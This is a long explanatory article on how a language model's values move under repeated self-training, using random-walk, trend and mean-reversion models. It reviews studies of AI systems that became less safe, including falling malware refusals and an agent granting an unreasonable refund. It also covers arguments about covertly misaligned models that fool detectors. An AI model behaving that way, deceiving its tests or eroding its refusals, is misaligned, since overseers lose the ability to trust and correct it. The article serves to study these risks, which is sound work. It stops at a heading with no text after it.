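# Random walk or mean reversion: testing how a language model's values move when it repeatedly trains on its own outputs

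## Models that train on their own outputs, and the question of where their values go

A large language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, most of it written by people. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. People once wrote nearly all of those examples, but now a model often writes them, and it is often the same model that the developer is about to train.

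In each round, the model generates several answers to every prompt in a list. A filter keeps some of them, for example by running generated code to see whether it works or by having a second model grade the answers. The developer fine-tunes a model on the answers that remain, and the new model generates the answers for the next round. *Selection* is any step that keeps some outputs for training and discards others.

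Training a model repeatedly on its own outputs is meant to improve its skills, but it can also change what the model refuses, recommends or favours. Here, "values" means only these tendencies, which can be measured. Small changes may add up over many rounds, or something in the loop may pull the values back.

### The loop and its variants

The training step takes several forms. *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches the model to reproduce the kept answers by raising the probability it assigns to each successive piece of their text. *Preference optimisation* uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In *self-distillation*, one copy of the model learns to match another copy's answers, or its full set of probabilities for each next word. *Reinforcement learning* assigns a numerical reward to each attempt at a task and makes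 high-reward attempts more likely.

A *generation* is one round in which a model produces data and a developer trains a model on them. A *lineage* is a chain of models in which each one's outputs train the next. M₀ is the original model, M₁ is the model after one generation, and so on. The two common designs both use data from M₁ to make M₂, but they start from different weights. A *continual update* trains M₁ further. A *restart update* trains a fresh copy of M₀, so that only data pass from one generation to the next. A change in the weights persists through continual updates until later training undoes it, even if it does not affect the model's outputs. It survives a restart update only if training on the data reproduces it.

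Following a lineage requires a *value score*, a number that measures one value or behavioural tendency on fixed test prompts. One common value score is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses.

### Safety before and after self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, compared scores of this kind before and after self-training. They use "misevolution" for cases where a self-improving system changes in harmful ways that nobody intended. Most of their results on trained weights concern Absolute-Zero, a method in which a single model alternates between proposing coding tasks and solving them. The model earns reward as proposer for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard to learn from, and as solver for correct solutions. The method checks solutions by running the code in Python, so it needs no outside data.

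The researchers tested four published Absolute-Zero models, with 7 or 14 billion weights, and the Qwen2.5 models from which they were trained. They gave every model harmful requests without using any trick to get around refusals. The requests came from HarmBench (400), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (more than 21,000), and automated judges marked each response safe or unsafe. The researchers also tested the two coding models on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 instructions to write malware, scored by the share refused.

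| Model | HarmBench, safe | HEx-PHI, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | RedCode-Gen, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| Base, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

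All fourteen scores fell. Most fell by 4 to 12 points, but refusals of malware requests nearly vanished, with the smaller coding model going from about 50 refusals in 160 to one. Shao and colleagues also report that safety declined even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so filtering out only explicitly harmful text would not have prevented the decline.

Other forms of self-training gave similar results. A Llama 3.1 model scored lower on a test of safe tool use after it trained on planning tasks it had generated itself, using a method named AgentGen. SEAgent, a system that operates a computer and builds its own curriculum from its failures, completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of test cases after training, up from 39.5% before. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs, so related value scores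 can move in opposite directions.

### Why two measurements are not enough

The smaller coding model's HarmBench score went from 70.5% to 63.5%. If its whole training run counts as one generation, the data contain only one change, of −7 points, which quite different processes can produce. A *random walk*, whose steps are independent and have no preferred direction, can easily produce it if a typical step is about 7 points. A steady *trend* of −7 points per generation fits exactly. So does a pull towards a *resting point* of 56.5% if each generation closes half the remaining distance, because the score starts 14 points above that level and loses 7.

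After nine more generations, the predictions of these accounts would differ widely. The trend would lower the score to 0.5%, while the pull would leave it at 56.5%. Under the random walk, the best forecast would still be 63.5%, but with a standard deviation of 21 points. The first increment doesn't favour any of these accounts, because each has a quantity that we can adjust to match that increment.

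All four HarmBench scores fell, which would happen one time in sixteen if the four runs were independent and their steps had no direction. This is mild evidence against a pure random walk, but it doesn't distinguish a trend from a pull towards a lower level, since scores would fall at first in both cases. The fourteen scores in the table are not fourteen independent trials, because several come from the same model.

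Shao and colleagues also repeated Absolute-Zero training on the two 7-billion-weight models for 200 steps, measuring HarmBench safety every ten steps. The smoothed curves slope downwards, which they interpret as cumulative erosion. The curves are better evidence of direction than the table, but a random walk can also move one way for a long time, and smoothing removes the step-to-step scatter that would help to identify one. Slow mean reversion would also look like a trend until it began to level off.

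Change can also be sudden, which any account built from many small steps would miss. In a separate experiment, the same researchers kept the weights fixed and let a simulated customer-service agent accumulate memories over 100 rounds. Its safety held steady until it collapsed at round 60, after the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it.

### Entropy, and the reply that fine-tuning falls back

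The broader dispute began informally, in blog posts and the comments under them. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025), in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, put forward the "Alignment Drift Hypothesis". An aligned system is, roughly, one whose aims and conduct match what its developers specified. The hypothesis is that such a system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers select at each stage for alignment as some fixed and imperfect test measures it. ("Drift" has its everyday meaning here. Mathematicians use the word for average movement in a fixed direction, for which "trend" is less confusing.)

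Their main argument is an analogy with thermodynamics. A warm pot in a cold room is a special arrangement of heat, and random molecular motion spreads the heat out. Alignment, on this view, is a special arrangement of weights, so haphazard changes to the weights should make a model less aligned. A burner can keep the pot warm until the fuel runs out. Selection may likewise stop keeping a model aligned, because a model that trains for long enough against a fixed measure learns to exploit the measure's flaws. They base this claim about selection on experience with reinforcement learning, and they call its resemblance to a finite supply of energy "probably just a cute coincidence".

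A cooling pot approaches room temperature, quickly at first and then slowly, and stays there. Taken literally, the analogy therefore implies that a model's values are pulled towards a resting point, and a bad one. Clymer and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe undetectable misalignment as an attractor state.

They also raise the best objection to their own argument. Hidden misalignment, like alignment, is a special arrangement, since the model must keep passing its tests, so it is unclear why random change would lead from one to the other. To explain why random change would favor misalignment, they offer a counting argument that depends on three claims about the space of possible weights. Covertly misaligned models must occupy a far larger region than aligned models that perform equally well, a path must connect the two regions without a loss of performance along the way,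 and long training must tend to end in the larger region wherever it began. They knew of no test of any of these claims.

Alignment eroded in some of their simulations and held in others. In one, each of 10,000 agents had a fixed chance of becoming misaligned at every step, and some were undetectable. Each step replaced the misaligned agents that a test could detect with aligned ones, whose traits were taken from the current population. The aligned share fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because this process removed the agents that became misaligned quickly. The decline was faster when few agents were stable at the start. Another simulation represented a model as four numbers, including its alignment and the amount by which a detector overstated that alignment. Small, occasional nudges against alignment accumulated as the detector grew less reliable, and alignment dropped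 to zero. Adding a penalty for fooling the detector prevented the drop to zero, and a large enough penalty kept the model aligned. The penalty acts as a pull toward alignment, and whether real training contains anything like it is an empirical question.

A small experiment on real models was largely inconclusive. The authors fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on neutral instruction-following data, then gave it dilemmas in which it had to choose between obeying the law and preserving itself. Its answers hardly changed. With gpt-4o-mini, misaligned answers became more common and then less common again, which the hypothesis does not predict. Neither model trained on its own outputs, so the experiment is about repeated modification in general. The authors concluded that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents. They pointed to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose written reasoning looks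 mostly benign even though its training included nothing to make it harmless or honest.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum made two objections that matter more for self-training than anything in the simulations. The first is that if random change breaks fine-tuning, the model should fall back towards the base model, with some incoherent bad behaviour but no new goals. This implies that the model's values would settle near those of the base model. The second is that a model that turns bad under reinforcement learning for task completion has not drifted, because its developers optimised for something other than alignment and got it. Its values would then be following a trend with a known cause.

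The Absolute-Zero results are relevant to the first objection. Two of the four models started as base models, so a fall back towards the base model cannot explain why they became less safe. The second objection fits them better, since the training rewarded only success at coding tasks. SEAgent and the AgentGen model started from fine-tuned systems, so both explanations remain possible for them.

### Asking models which way they would change

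If something does pull values back, a model's own preferences may be part of it. Snider, in *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?*, tested this idea on 22 models from five companies with a questionnaire covering 173 traits, such as "honest", "deceptive" and "slow". Each model rated how much it would want developers to give it more of each trait, and then less, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly want). Snider asked each question five times, which gave about 1,700 answers per model. Snider also rated each trait from −2 to +2 for alignment and computed the correlation between those ratings and the answers.

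Every model opposed becoming more deceptive or more harmful, but otherwise they differed greatly. The correlation was 0.733 for OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, 0.723 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.037 for xAI's Grok 4.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. A preference for pleasant words explained part of the effect. With a statistical control for how positive each word sounds to people, the correlations outside the Grok family shrank by 31% to 77% but stayed positive, and those of all the Grok models turned negative. Snider concluded that alignment is a target most companies train toward, because a natural attractor should have drawn in all five.

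A reader objected that xAI had deliberately trained Grok away from a friendly default, so Grok's answers cannot show that no attractor exists. Snider replied that if one company could train a model out of the attractor, it cannot be very strong. Both points are fair, and the survey is not enough to choose between them, because where a model ends up depends on both the outside training and the attractor's strength. To measure the attractor's strength alone, one would have to stop the outside training and see whether the model returns to the friendly default.

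Self-report also has weaknesses, which the post acknowledges. A model may give the answer that its training rewarded. GPT-4o opposed becoming more sycophantic, although OpenAI had acknowledged that it flattered users. Grok 4.1 rated "more scheming" both 1 and 5 on different runs. One person made the alignment ratings, treating obedience as good and autonomy as bad, which many would dispute. Snider proposes a sounder test, which is to ask models whether they want a change, fine-tune them in that direction, and measure whether those that objected are harder to change.

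### What depends on the answer

A developer who runs a self-training loop for many generations needs to know what maintenance it requires. If changes accumulate without bound, someone must keep measuring and correcting them for as long as the loop runs, and the corrections must keep up with the changes. Shao and colleagues tried one correction on the smaller base model, whose HarmBench score had fallen from 64% to 59.5%. A short round of safety training raised it to 62.75%. If every generation lost 4.5 points and every correction restored 3.25, the score would be 12.5 points below its starting value after ten generations.

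If repeated training pulls the model's values toward a resting point, the developer has to find out where that point is and whether it is acceptable. If it is not, repeatedly correcting the model works poorly, because further training pulls the values back. The developer would do better to move the resting point by changing the loop's data, selection or starting weights.

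## The candidate processes and what each predicts

The equations for the random walk, the trend and the pull towards a resting point give exact forecasts for a lineage's later generations. X(t) is the value score after t generations, here a refusal rate from 0 to 1, and x₀ is the score of M₀.

The forecasts are statistics across many lineages. Suppose a developer starts a thousand lineages from M₀ and runs the same loop in each, with different random numbers. The *mean* is their average score at generation t. The *variance* is the average squared distance from that mean, and its square root, the *standard deviation*, measures the typical spread. The *correlation* between two generations measures how well a lineage's score in one predicts its score in the other. The running example is a score that starts at 0.70, with a noise size σ of 0.03 and a test that measures the score without error.

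### The random walk

In a random walk, each generation adds an independent random change to the score:

X(t+1) = X(t) + σε

Here ε is a new random number in every generation, with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. The version in continuous time is

dX = σ dW

where dX is the change in the score during a very short time dt, and dW is the change in W, a process known as Brownian motion or the Wiener process. Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, defines W by three properties. It starts at zero, its changes over separate intervals are independent, and its change over an interval of length Δt is normal with mean 0 and variance Δt. If one generation is the unit of time, both equations give the same predictions for whole generations.

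The mean stays at x₀ because upward and downward changes are equally likely. The variances of independent changes add up, so the variance after t generations is σ²t and the spread is σ√t. In the example, the spread is 0.095 after 10 generations and 0.30 after 100. The spread never stops growing, so there is no long-run distribution.

This linear growth in variance usually indicates a random walk, but it doesn't mean the scores follow a normal distribution. The thesis *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) describes physical systems, such as tiny beads moving through a mesh of protein filaments, in which variance grows linearly but extreme displacements are more common than in a normal distribution. A lineage could show the same pattern if some generations were much noisier than others.

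In a random walk, the correlation between the scores at generation s and a later generation t is √(s/t), which gives 0.71 for generations 10 and 20 and 0.95 for generations 90 and 100. Late scores therefore closely resemble their neighbours even though successive changes are unrelated, which makes a single path easy to misread. About 35% of random walks stay on one side of their starting value throughout their first ten generations. *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution* (Lande, 1976) similarly warns that undirected change in fossils will occasionally look like a trend.

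### The random walk with a trend

A trend adds the same amount, μ, to every generation's change:

dX = μ dt + σ dW, or X(t+1) = X(t) + μ + σε

The mean is x₀ + μt. The variance and correlations are the same as in the plain random walk, because adding a constant to every lineage does not change the differences between them. There is again no long-run distribution.

After t generations, the trend has moved the value by |μ|t, while the spread is σ√t, so any nonzero trend eventually exceeds the spread. The two are equal at t = (σ/μ)². With σ = 0.03 and a trend of 0.01 per generation, up or down, this happens after 9 generations, when both equal 0.09. A trend of 0.001 would take 900 generations. A trend too weak to notice in a short experiment can therefore account for most of the movement in a long one.

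### The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process

This process adds a pull towards a resting point m, which grows in proportion to the distance from m:

dX = θ(m − X) dt + σ dW

The restoring strength θ sets how fast a displacement shrinks. Above m the first term is negative and lowers the score, and below m it is positive and raises it. The version per generation is

X(t+1) = m + φ(X(t) − m) + σε

The persistence φ, equal to e^(−θ), is the fraction of a displacement from m that remains after one generation. If φ is 1, m drops out of the equation and the process is a random walk. If φ is 0, each generation's score is an independent draw around m.

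The noise averages out over many lineages, so the expected displacement after t generations is φᵗ times the original. The half-life is the t for which φᵗ equals one half, which is ln 2 / θ. For φ = 0.9, θ is 0.105 and the half-life is 6.6 generations. If the resting point is 0.50, the mean score falls from 0.70 to 0.60 in 6.6 generations and to 0.55 in 13.2.

*The stationary variance.* Multiplying every displacement by φ multiplies the variance by φ², and each generation's noise then adds σ². Writing V for the variance, V(t+1) = φ²V(t) + σ². The variance stops changing when V = φ²V + σ², which gives

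V = σ² / (1 − φ²)

For φ = 0.9 and σ = 0.03, V is 0.0009 / 0.19 = 0.0047, a spread of 0.069. If the models start out identical, the spread reaches 0.065 after 10 generations. It settles quickly because the gap between the current and final variance is multiplied by φ² each generation, so its half-life is half that of a score's displacement from m. In the long run, scores are normally distributed with mean m and variance V, so about 95% of them lie within 0.135 of m.

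In continuous time, the stationary variance is σ²/(2θ). This σ is slightly larger than the per-generation one, because the pull shrinks some of the noise before the generation ends. At φ = 0.9, a continuous σ of 0.0316 corresponds to 0.03 per generation.

| | Random walk | Trend, μ = −0.01 | Ornstein–Uhlenbeck, φ = 0.9, m = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean at generation t | x₀ | x₀ + μt | m + φᵗ(x₀ − m) |
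| Variance at generation t | σ²t | σ²t | σ²(1 − φ²ᵗ) / (1 − φ²) |
| Correlation of generations s and t | √(s/t) | √(s/t) | φ^(t−s), once the variance has settled |
| Long-run distribution | none | none | normal, variance σ² / (1 − φ²) |
| Mean and spread, t = 10 | 0.70 ± 0.095 | 0.60 ± 0.095 | 0.57 ± 0.065 |
| Mean and spread, t = 100 | 0.70 ± 0.30 | −0.30 ± 0.30 | 0.50 ± 0.069 |

The frequency of mains electricity is an example of such a process. It wanders from its nominal value, and grid regulation pulls it back. *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI* (2026) fits the model to real mains measurements by regressing each reading on the one before. The slope b is the persistence over one measurement interval Δ, and the restoring strength is −ln b / Δ.

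In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) used a similar model to study drift in language models, but over the turns of a conversation instead of training generations. At each turn they measured how far a model's next-word probabilities diverged from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which also received the user's original goal. They then fitted the change in divergence as a + bD, where D is the current divergence. A negative b implies a pull towards a resting point of −a/b, with persistence 1 + b. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated resting point was 20.4, and reminding the model of the user's goal lowered it to 17.6. The divergences levelled off within about ten turns. The weights never changed, so the result is about how a model reads a growing conversation and isn't evidence about self-training.

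### From gas molecules to evolving traits

The process comes from physics, where George Uhlenbeck and Leonard Ornstein used it in *On the Theory of the Brownian Motion* (1930) to describe the velocity of a particle suspended in a fluid. Molecular collisions change the velocity at random while friction pulls it towards zero. Lande brought the process into evolutionary biology in 1976 as a model of a population's average trait, such as tooth size. In his model, natural selection pulls the trait towards an optimum, and chance in which individuals become parents adds noise. Thomas Hansen adapted the process in 1997 to compare species, letting the optimum depend on a species' way of life. Hansen, Pienaar and Orzack extended that work to moving optima in *A Comparative Method for Studying Adaptation to a Randomly Evolving Environment* (2008). Lande's version is the closest precedent for a lineage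 of language models, because both proceed in discrete generations, each descended from a finite sample of the previous one.

### What a pull does and does not guarantee

A mean-reverting score has a finite stationary variance V, but its largest excursions still grow without limit. *Ornstein Uhlenbeck process*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives the long-run bound on these excursions at time t as √(2V ln t). Between generations 100 and 10,000, this bound grows by a factor of 1.4, while a random walk's spread grows tenfold.

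For safety, the time until a score first crosses some limit may matter more than the score's average spread. Lande calculated this time for a trait that starts at its optimum. Without any pull back to the optimum, the expected time to move a distance z in either direction is (z/σ)² generations, which is 25 generations for a distance of 0.15 and 100 for 0.30. Solving Lande's equation for φ = 0.9, with time treated as continuous, gives about 60 generations for 0.15 and about 39,000 for 0.30. A moderate pull therefore delays large movements much more than ordinary ones. Crossing times have a skewed distribution, and Lande pointed out that the most probable time is considerably shorter than the expected one.

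A pull also does not keep the score within bounds if the resting point moves at random. Hansen and colleagues modelled this case by letting the optimum depend on a second quantity that follows a random walk. Suppose the resting point takes random steps with a standard deviation of 0.01 per generation. After 100 generations its spread is 0.10, which is larger than the 0.069 by which scores vary around a fixed resting point, and it continues to grow. The score may follow its resting point closely throughout, so a strong pull does not rule out unlimited long-run movement.

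### Why short records look alike

Over a period much shorter than the half-life, an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process is almost indistinguishable from a random walk with a trend. When θt is small, φᵗ is approximately 1 − θt, and the mean becomes

x₀ + θ(m − x₀)t

Early in a mean-reverting process, the expected value follows approximately a straight line with trend μ = θ(m − x₀). The variance is close to σ²t because the pull toward m has had little time to act on the accumulated noise. If the lineage starts at its resting point m, the apparent trend is zero and the process initially looks like a plain random walk.

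A weak pull can be hard to distinguish from a trend over a few generations. For example, a pull with a persistence of 0.99 (a half-life of 69 generations) and a resting point of 0.20 can be compared with a trend of −0.005 per generation. Starting from 0.70, both predict a mean of 0.675 after 5 generations, to three decimal places. The spread is 0.067 under the trend and 0.066 under the pull, and an experimenter would need around 5,000 lineages to detect that difference reliably. After 100 generations, the trend predicts a mean of 0.20 and the pull predicts 0.38.

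Half-lives this long are not unusual. In Lande's worked example, a trait starts five standard deviations from its optimum under weak selection, and the half-life is about 350 generations. After 25 generations, the average population has covered only 5% of the distance. Running more lineages reduces the error on the early part of the curve, but the candidate processes make the same predictions there.

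Measurements can also be too infrequent. If many half-lives pass between them, successive scores are nearly independent draws around the resting point. Researchers can then estimate the resting point and the spread of the scores, but not the strength of the pull.

### Two resting points with a barrier between them

The pull in an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process grows with distance without limit, so it leads back to the same resting point from anywhere. Some systems have more than one. Physicists describe them with a *potential*, a landscape whose height at X is U(X). The score tends to move downhill, at a speed equal to the slope, while noise shakes it:

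dX = −U′(X) dt + σ dW

U′ is the slope of the landscape. A single bowl of the form θ(X − m)²/2 gives the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Two valleys with a ridge between them give two resting points and a barrier. One such landscape produces the equation

dX = −1.11 (X − 0.2)(X − 0.5)(X − 0.8) dt + σ dW

The score has two stable points, 0.2 and 0.8, with a barrier between them at 0.5. A lineage at 0.6 tends to rise toward 0.8, and one at 0.4 tends to fall toward 0.2. Near either stable point, the score behaves like an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with θ = 0.2 and a half-life of 3.5 generations.

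Noise occasionally carries a lineage over the barrier. *Entropic stochastic resonance* (2009) gives the standard formula for the rate, which is accurate when the barrier is high compared with the noise:

rate = √(U″(rest) × |U″(barrier)|) / 2π × e^(−2ΔU/σ²)

U″ measures how sharply the landscape curves at each place, and ΔU is the height of the barrier above the resting point. The exponential makes the rate very sensitive to noise. The average wait for a lineage in this landscape to cross is about 7,000 generations when σ = 0.03 and more than 3 million when σ = 0.02.

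Lineages that start at 0.8 soon have a stable spread of about 0.05, and an observer would reasonably conclude that they revert to 0.8. The variance later rises as more lineages cross to the other resting point, about one in seventy by generation 100. The mean moves slowly from 0.8 towards 0.5, although hardly any lineage stays near 0.5. Correlations between generations first dip as small fluctuations fade, then decline slowly, at the rate of the crossings. The long-run distribution is proportional to e^(−2U/σ²), which has a peak at each resting point. The two peaks are equal here, but in an uneven landscape the deeper valley holds more lineages.

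Under this process, a lineage's long period of stability does little to rule out a sudden, large move. The safety of Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent followed this pattern, holding steady for 60 rounds and then collapsing. But this one path is weak evidence for a barrier, because a single unusual input could also cause a sudden change in a system with only one resting point.

Two competing pulls can still produce a single resting point. Ponciano, Godineau and colleagues (2026), in *Novel models of trait evolution via an expansion of Lande's fitness function*, analysed a trait for which survival favours one value and reproduction another. If both pulls grow in proportion to distance, they combine into one pull towards an average of the two optima, weighted by the strength of each pull. For example, a pull of strength 0.08 towards a refusal rate of 0.9 and one of 0.02 towards 0.4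 act together like a pull of 0.10 towards 0.8. Strengthening either pull moves the resting point, even if both targets stay the same. Ponciano and colleagues obtained two peaks only when the strength of selection varied between environments, which makes the averaged pull weaken far from each optimum.

### Scales with ends

A refusal rate must lie between 0 and 1, but two of the processes can give values outside that range. A trend of −0.01 per generation predicts a mean of −0.30 after 100 generations. The random walk's mean stays at 0.70, but its spread of 0.30 puts about one lineage in six above 1. Both processes are approximations that hold only while the score is well inside its range.

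The loop determines how the score behaves at the ends of its range. A *reflecting* end lets the score move back inside. A random walk between two reflecting ends spreads out until all scores are equally likely, with a standard deviation of 0.29. An *absorbing* end keeps any lineage that reaches it. *Structural Drift* describes a simple case in which someone tosses a biased coin a fixed number of times and uses the observed share of heads as the bias for the next round. If a round produces no heads, the coin can never land heads again. A simple text model can lose words in the same way when it repeatedly learns from its own output, and *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) reports that rare words disappear first. A refusal rate of 0 is absorbing unless something in the loop, such as a fresh copy of M₀, can bring refusals back.

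If the walk has no preferred direction and never leaves 0 or 1 once it gets there, the mean refusal rate across lineages still doesn't change. Of many lineages that start at 0.70, 70% end at 1 and 30% at 0, so the average stays at 0.70 even though no lineage remains near it.

The standard deviation on this scale cannot exceed 0.5, so the variance must eventually level off even without a restoring pull, which an observer could mistake for mean reversion. The level at which it settles helps to distinguish the two. A standard deviation that settles at 0.07, with values far from either end of the scale, requires a pull, while one that settles near 0.3 may not.

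A common remedy is to replace the score X with its log-odds, ln(X / (1 − X)), which can take any value. Lande recommended transformations of this general kind to find a scale on which variability does not depend on the average. A step of 0.12 in log-odds changes the score by 0.03 near 0.5 but by only about 0.006 near 0.95, so the score moves in smaller steps as it approaches 0 or 1 and never crosses either.

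The choice of scale affects the conclusions. Suppose the log-odds follow a random walk with steps of 0.12 and no trend, and the score starts at 0.90. After 100 generations, half the lineages are above 0.90 and half below, but scores have more room to fall than to rise, so the mean score has dropped to about 0.85. Someone who averaged the raw scores would report a decline in safety, even though the average log-odds show no trend.

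### Several values at once

A model has many values, and a loop may hold some more firmly than others. For several scores, X and m become lists of numbers, and the restoring strength becomes a matrix Θ:

dX = Θ(m − X) dt + σ dW

The entry in row i and column j of Θ sets how strongly a displacement of score j affects the movement of score i. If all the off-diagonal entries are zero, each score reverts at its own rate and has its own half-life. Chen works through the noise-free version of this case, in which a point returns to the origin faster along one axis than along the other.

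When other entries differ from zero, the scores influence each other, so it makes sense to track combinations of scores. Certain combinations, the *eigenvectors* of Θ, keep their proportions as they shrink, each at a rate called its *eigenvalue*. A large eigenvalue means that the loop pulls the model back strongly in that direction. An eigenvalue of zero means that the model can follow a random walk in that direction, however strong the pull is in others.

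*Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (Liardi, Sas and colleagues, 2025) studies a chain of random walkers in which springs link neighbours and a separate force can pull each walker towards a home position. The springs cancel out of the equation for the group's average position, so without the home force that average follows a random walk, however stiff the springs are.

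For example, suppose we track two value scores, the share of malware requests that a model refuses and the share of weapons requests that it refuses. In each generation, both scores move towards each other by 5% of the gap between them, and each receives independent noise of 0.03. The gap then has a persistence of 0.9, while the average of the two scores has a persistence of 1. After 100 generations, the spread of the gap has levelled off at 0.10, while the spread of the average has reached 0.21 and will keep growing without limit.

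If we measured only the gap, we would find a half-life of 6.6 generations and conclude that the model's values revert to a mean. But if we measured only malware refusals, we would see a spread of 0.22, with 95% of the variance coming from the free direction, and conclude that the values follow a random walk.

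## Where random movement comes from

A self-training loop produces random changes even if no filter removes anything and nothing in the loop favours one outcome. In each generation, the model writes a finite sample of the text it could have written. By chance, that sample differs a little from the model's actual tendencies, and the next model learns those differences when it trains on the sample.

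### Refitting a bell curve

The simplest model of this kind is a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation s and a mean that changes. In each generation, we draw n independent numbers from the distribution and use their average as the next mean. This average differs from the current mean by a random error with standard deviation s/√n, which is the loop's noise size. Each generation adds a new, independent error, and the procedure never uses the original mean again, so the mean follows an exact random walk. With s = 1 and n = 100, each step is about 0.1, and after 100 generations the standard deviation of the mean across lineages is 1, the same as that of the original distribution.

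*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) analyses this case and a second one where the mean is known and each generation re-estimates the variance. Each re-estimate multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, so the expected variance never changes. The variance still shrinks in most lineages, because a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. In 10,000 simulated lineages with n = 100, about 10% had lost at least 95% of their variance after 100 generations, and over 70% had after 500. A few lineages with very large variances kept the average up.

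If the loop re-estimates both the mean and the variance, the mean takes smaller steps as the variance shrinks. In almost every lineage, the mean eventually stops at whatever value it has reached by chance. An observer could mistake this for a pull towards a resting point, although with samples of 2,000 the mean would take thousands of generations to stop.

### Word frequencies and the Wright–Fisher process

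Language models choose among separate options, so a table of word frequencies is a closer analogy than a bell curve. The table generates text by drawing words at random in proportion to their frequencies. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* proves that refitting the table to its own text is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of chance in population genetics. In that model, each member of a new generation copies a gene variant from a randomly chosen parent. Here, the words correspond to the variants and the sampled text to the population.

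Suppose a word has share p and the new text contains M words. The word's share in the next generation then has

mean = p, variance = p(1 − p)/M

The same formulas apply to any tendency that each sampled answer either shows or doesn't, if the next model reproduces the observed share exactly. For a tendency shown in 90% of 2,000 answers, the noise size is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000), or about 0.0067, which is about 13 answers more or fewer than the expected 1,800. After 100 generations, the spread is 0.066.

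Only answers in which the tendency could appear count towards the sample size. If just 100 of the 2,000 prompts give the model a reason to refuse, a refusal rate of 90% moves by 3 percentage points per generation. A value score can therefore be noisy even when the training set is large.

These steps are largest when the current share is 0.5 and shrink to zero at 0 and 1, unlike the constant steps of an ideal random walk. According to *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026), each generation multiplies the expected diversity, measured as the probability that two randomly drawn items differ, by 1 − 1/n. With n = 2,000, expected diversity takes 1,386 generations to halve. For a common tendency, a random walk with constant steps is a good approximation over a few dozen generations.

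Replacing only part of the text in each generation makes the steps smaller but doesn't change a word's chance of eventually making up the whole text. That chance equals the word's starting share, as with a refusal rate that can get stuck at 0 or 1.

### How rare forms vanish while their expected share stays constant

A word that occurs once in a long text is expected to occur once in the next text sampled from it, but the actual number varies. There is a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of more. A word that becomes more common can become rare again, but one that disappears cannot return, so nearly all such words eventually disappear. The expected share stays constant only because each word has a tiny chance of eventually filling the entire text.

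*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* measured the losses with a model that predicts each word from the previous two. After 12 generations of full replacement, 47% of the original vocabulary remained for the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle, 45% for Jane Austen and 41% for Charles Darwin. Only 16% to 21% of three-word sequences survived, because all the words in a sequence must survive and appear again in the same order.

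Rare behaviours can be lost in the same way. If a model does something in one answer out of 1,000, a batch of 2,000 answers has a 13.5% chance of containing no example. *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (Benati, Londei and colleagues, 2025) gives an approximate formula for the probability that a rare form has disappeared by generation t: e^(−2Mp/t), where M is the number of answers per generation and p is the form's initial frequency. For this behaviour, the formula gives 67% by generation 10. The loss could improve safety if the behaviour is a kind of harmful answer, or reduce it if the behaviour is an important kind of refusal.

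Benati and colleagues also tested the theory on a trained network. They taught a small network to predict sequences with 30 possible states, then repeatedly retrained it on its own predictions until it lost a state. In 100 lineages with 100,000 samples per generation, the first loss came after 311 generations on average. The distribution of loss times was statistically indistinguishable from the one the theory predicts from sampling noise alone, with no adjustable parameters.

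Gilestro found that other small networks departed from the Wright–Fisher prediction in opposite directions. Networks that generate sequences lost diversity more slowly because they gave some probability to items absent from their training data. An image generator lost diversity faster because it favoured its most common outputs, going from thirty kinds of handwritten digit to one within fifteen generations. Gilestro reproduced each departure by adding one parameter to the copying step. Unlike noise, such a bias acts in the same direction every generation, and it can soon have a larger effect than noise. If a network sharpened its probabilities as much as sampling at a temperature of 0.9 does, a tendency of 90% would rise to 92% in one generation. That rise is three times the size of the noise for 2,000 answers.

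### Model collapse since 2024

This degradation is called *model collapse*. It became widely discussed in July 2024, when Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* in Nature. Their paper included the bell-curve case, in which the mean wanders while the variance shrinks, and an experiment in which language models began repeating phrases within ten generations. Borji (2024), in *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)*, describes the effect as a feedback loop that compounds errors.

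Later studies showed that the outcome depends heavily on how the training loop is set up, and that keeping old data or adding fresh human text can limit the damage. Xu and colleagues object to definitions of collapse that use the average error across many lineages, because a few extreme lineages can dominate that average and a developer usually runs only one lineage. They define collapse by the probability that a lineage ends up far from the truth.

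Fast collapse may not always come from learning. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, traced one kind to the random numbers that researchers use when generating text.

### How much data would bound the walk

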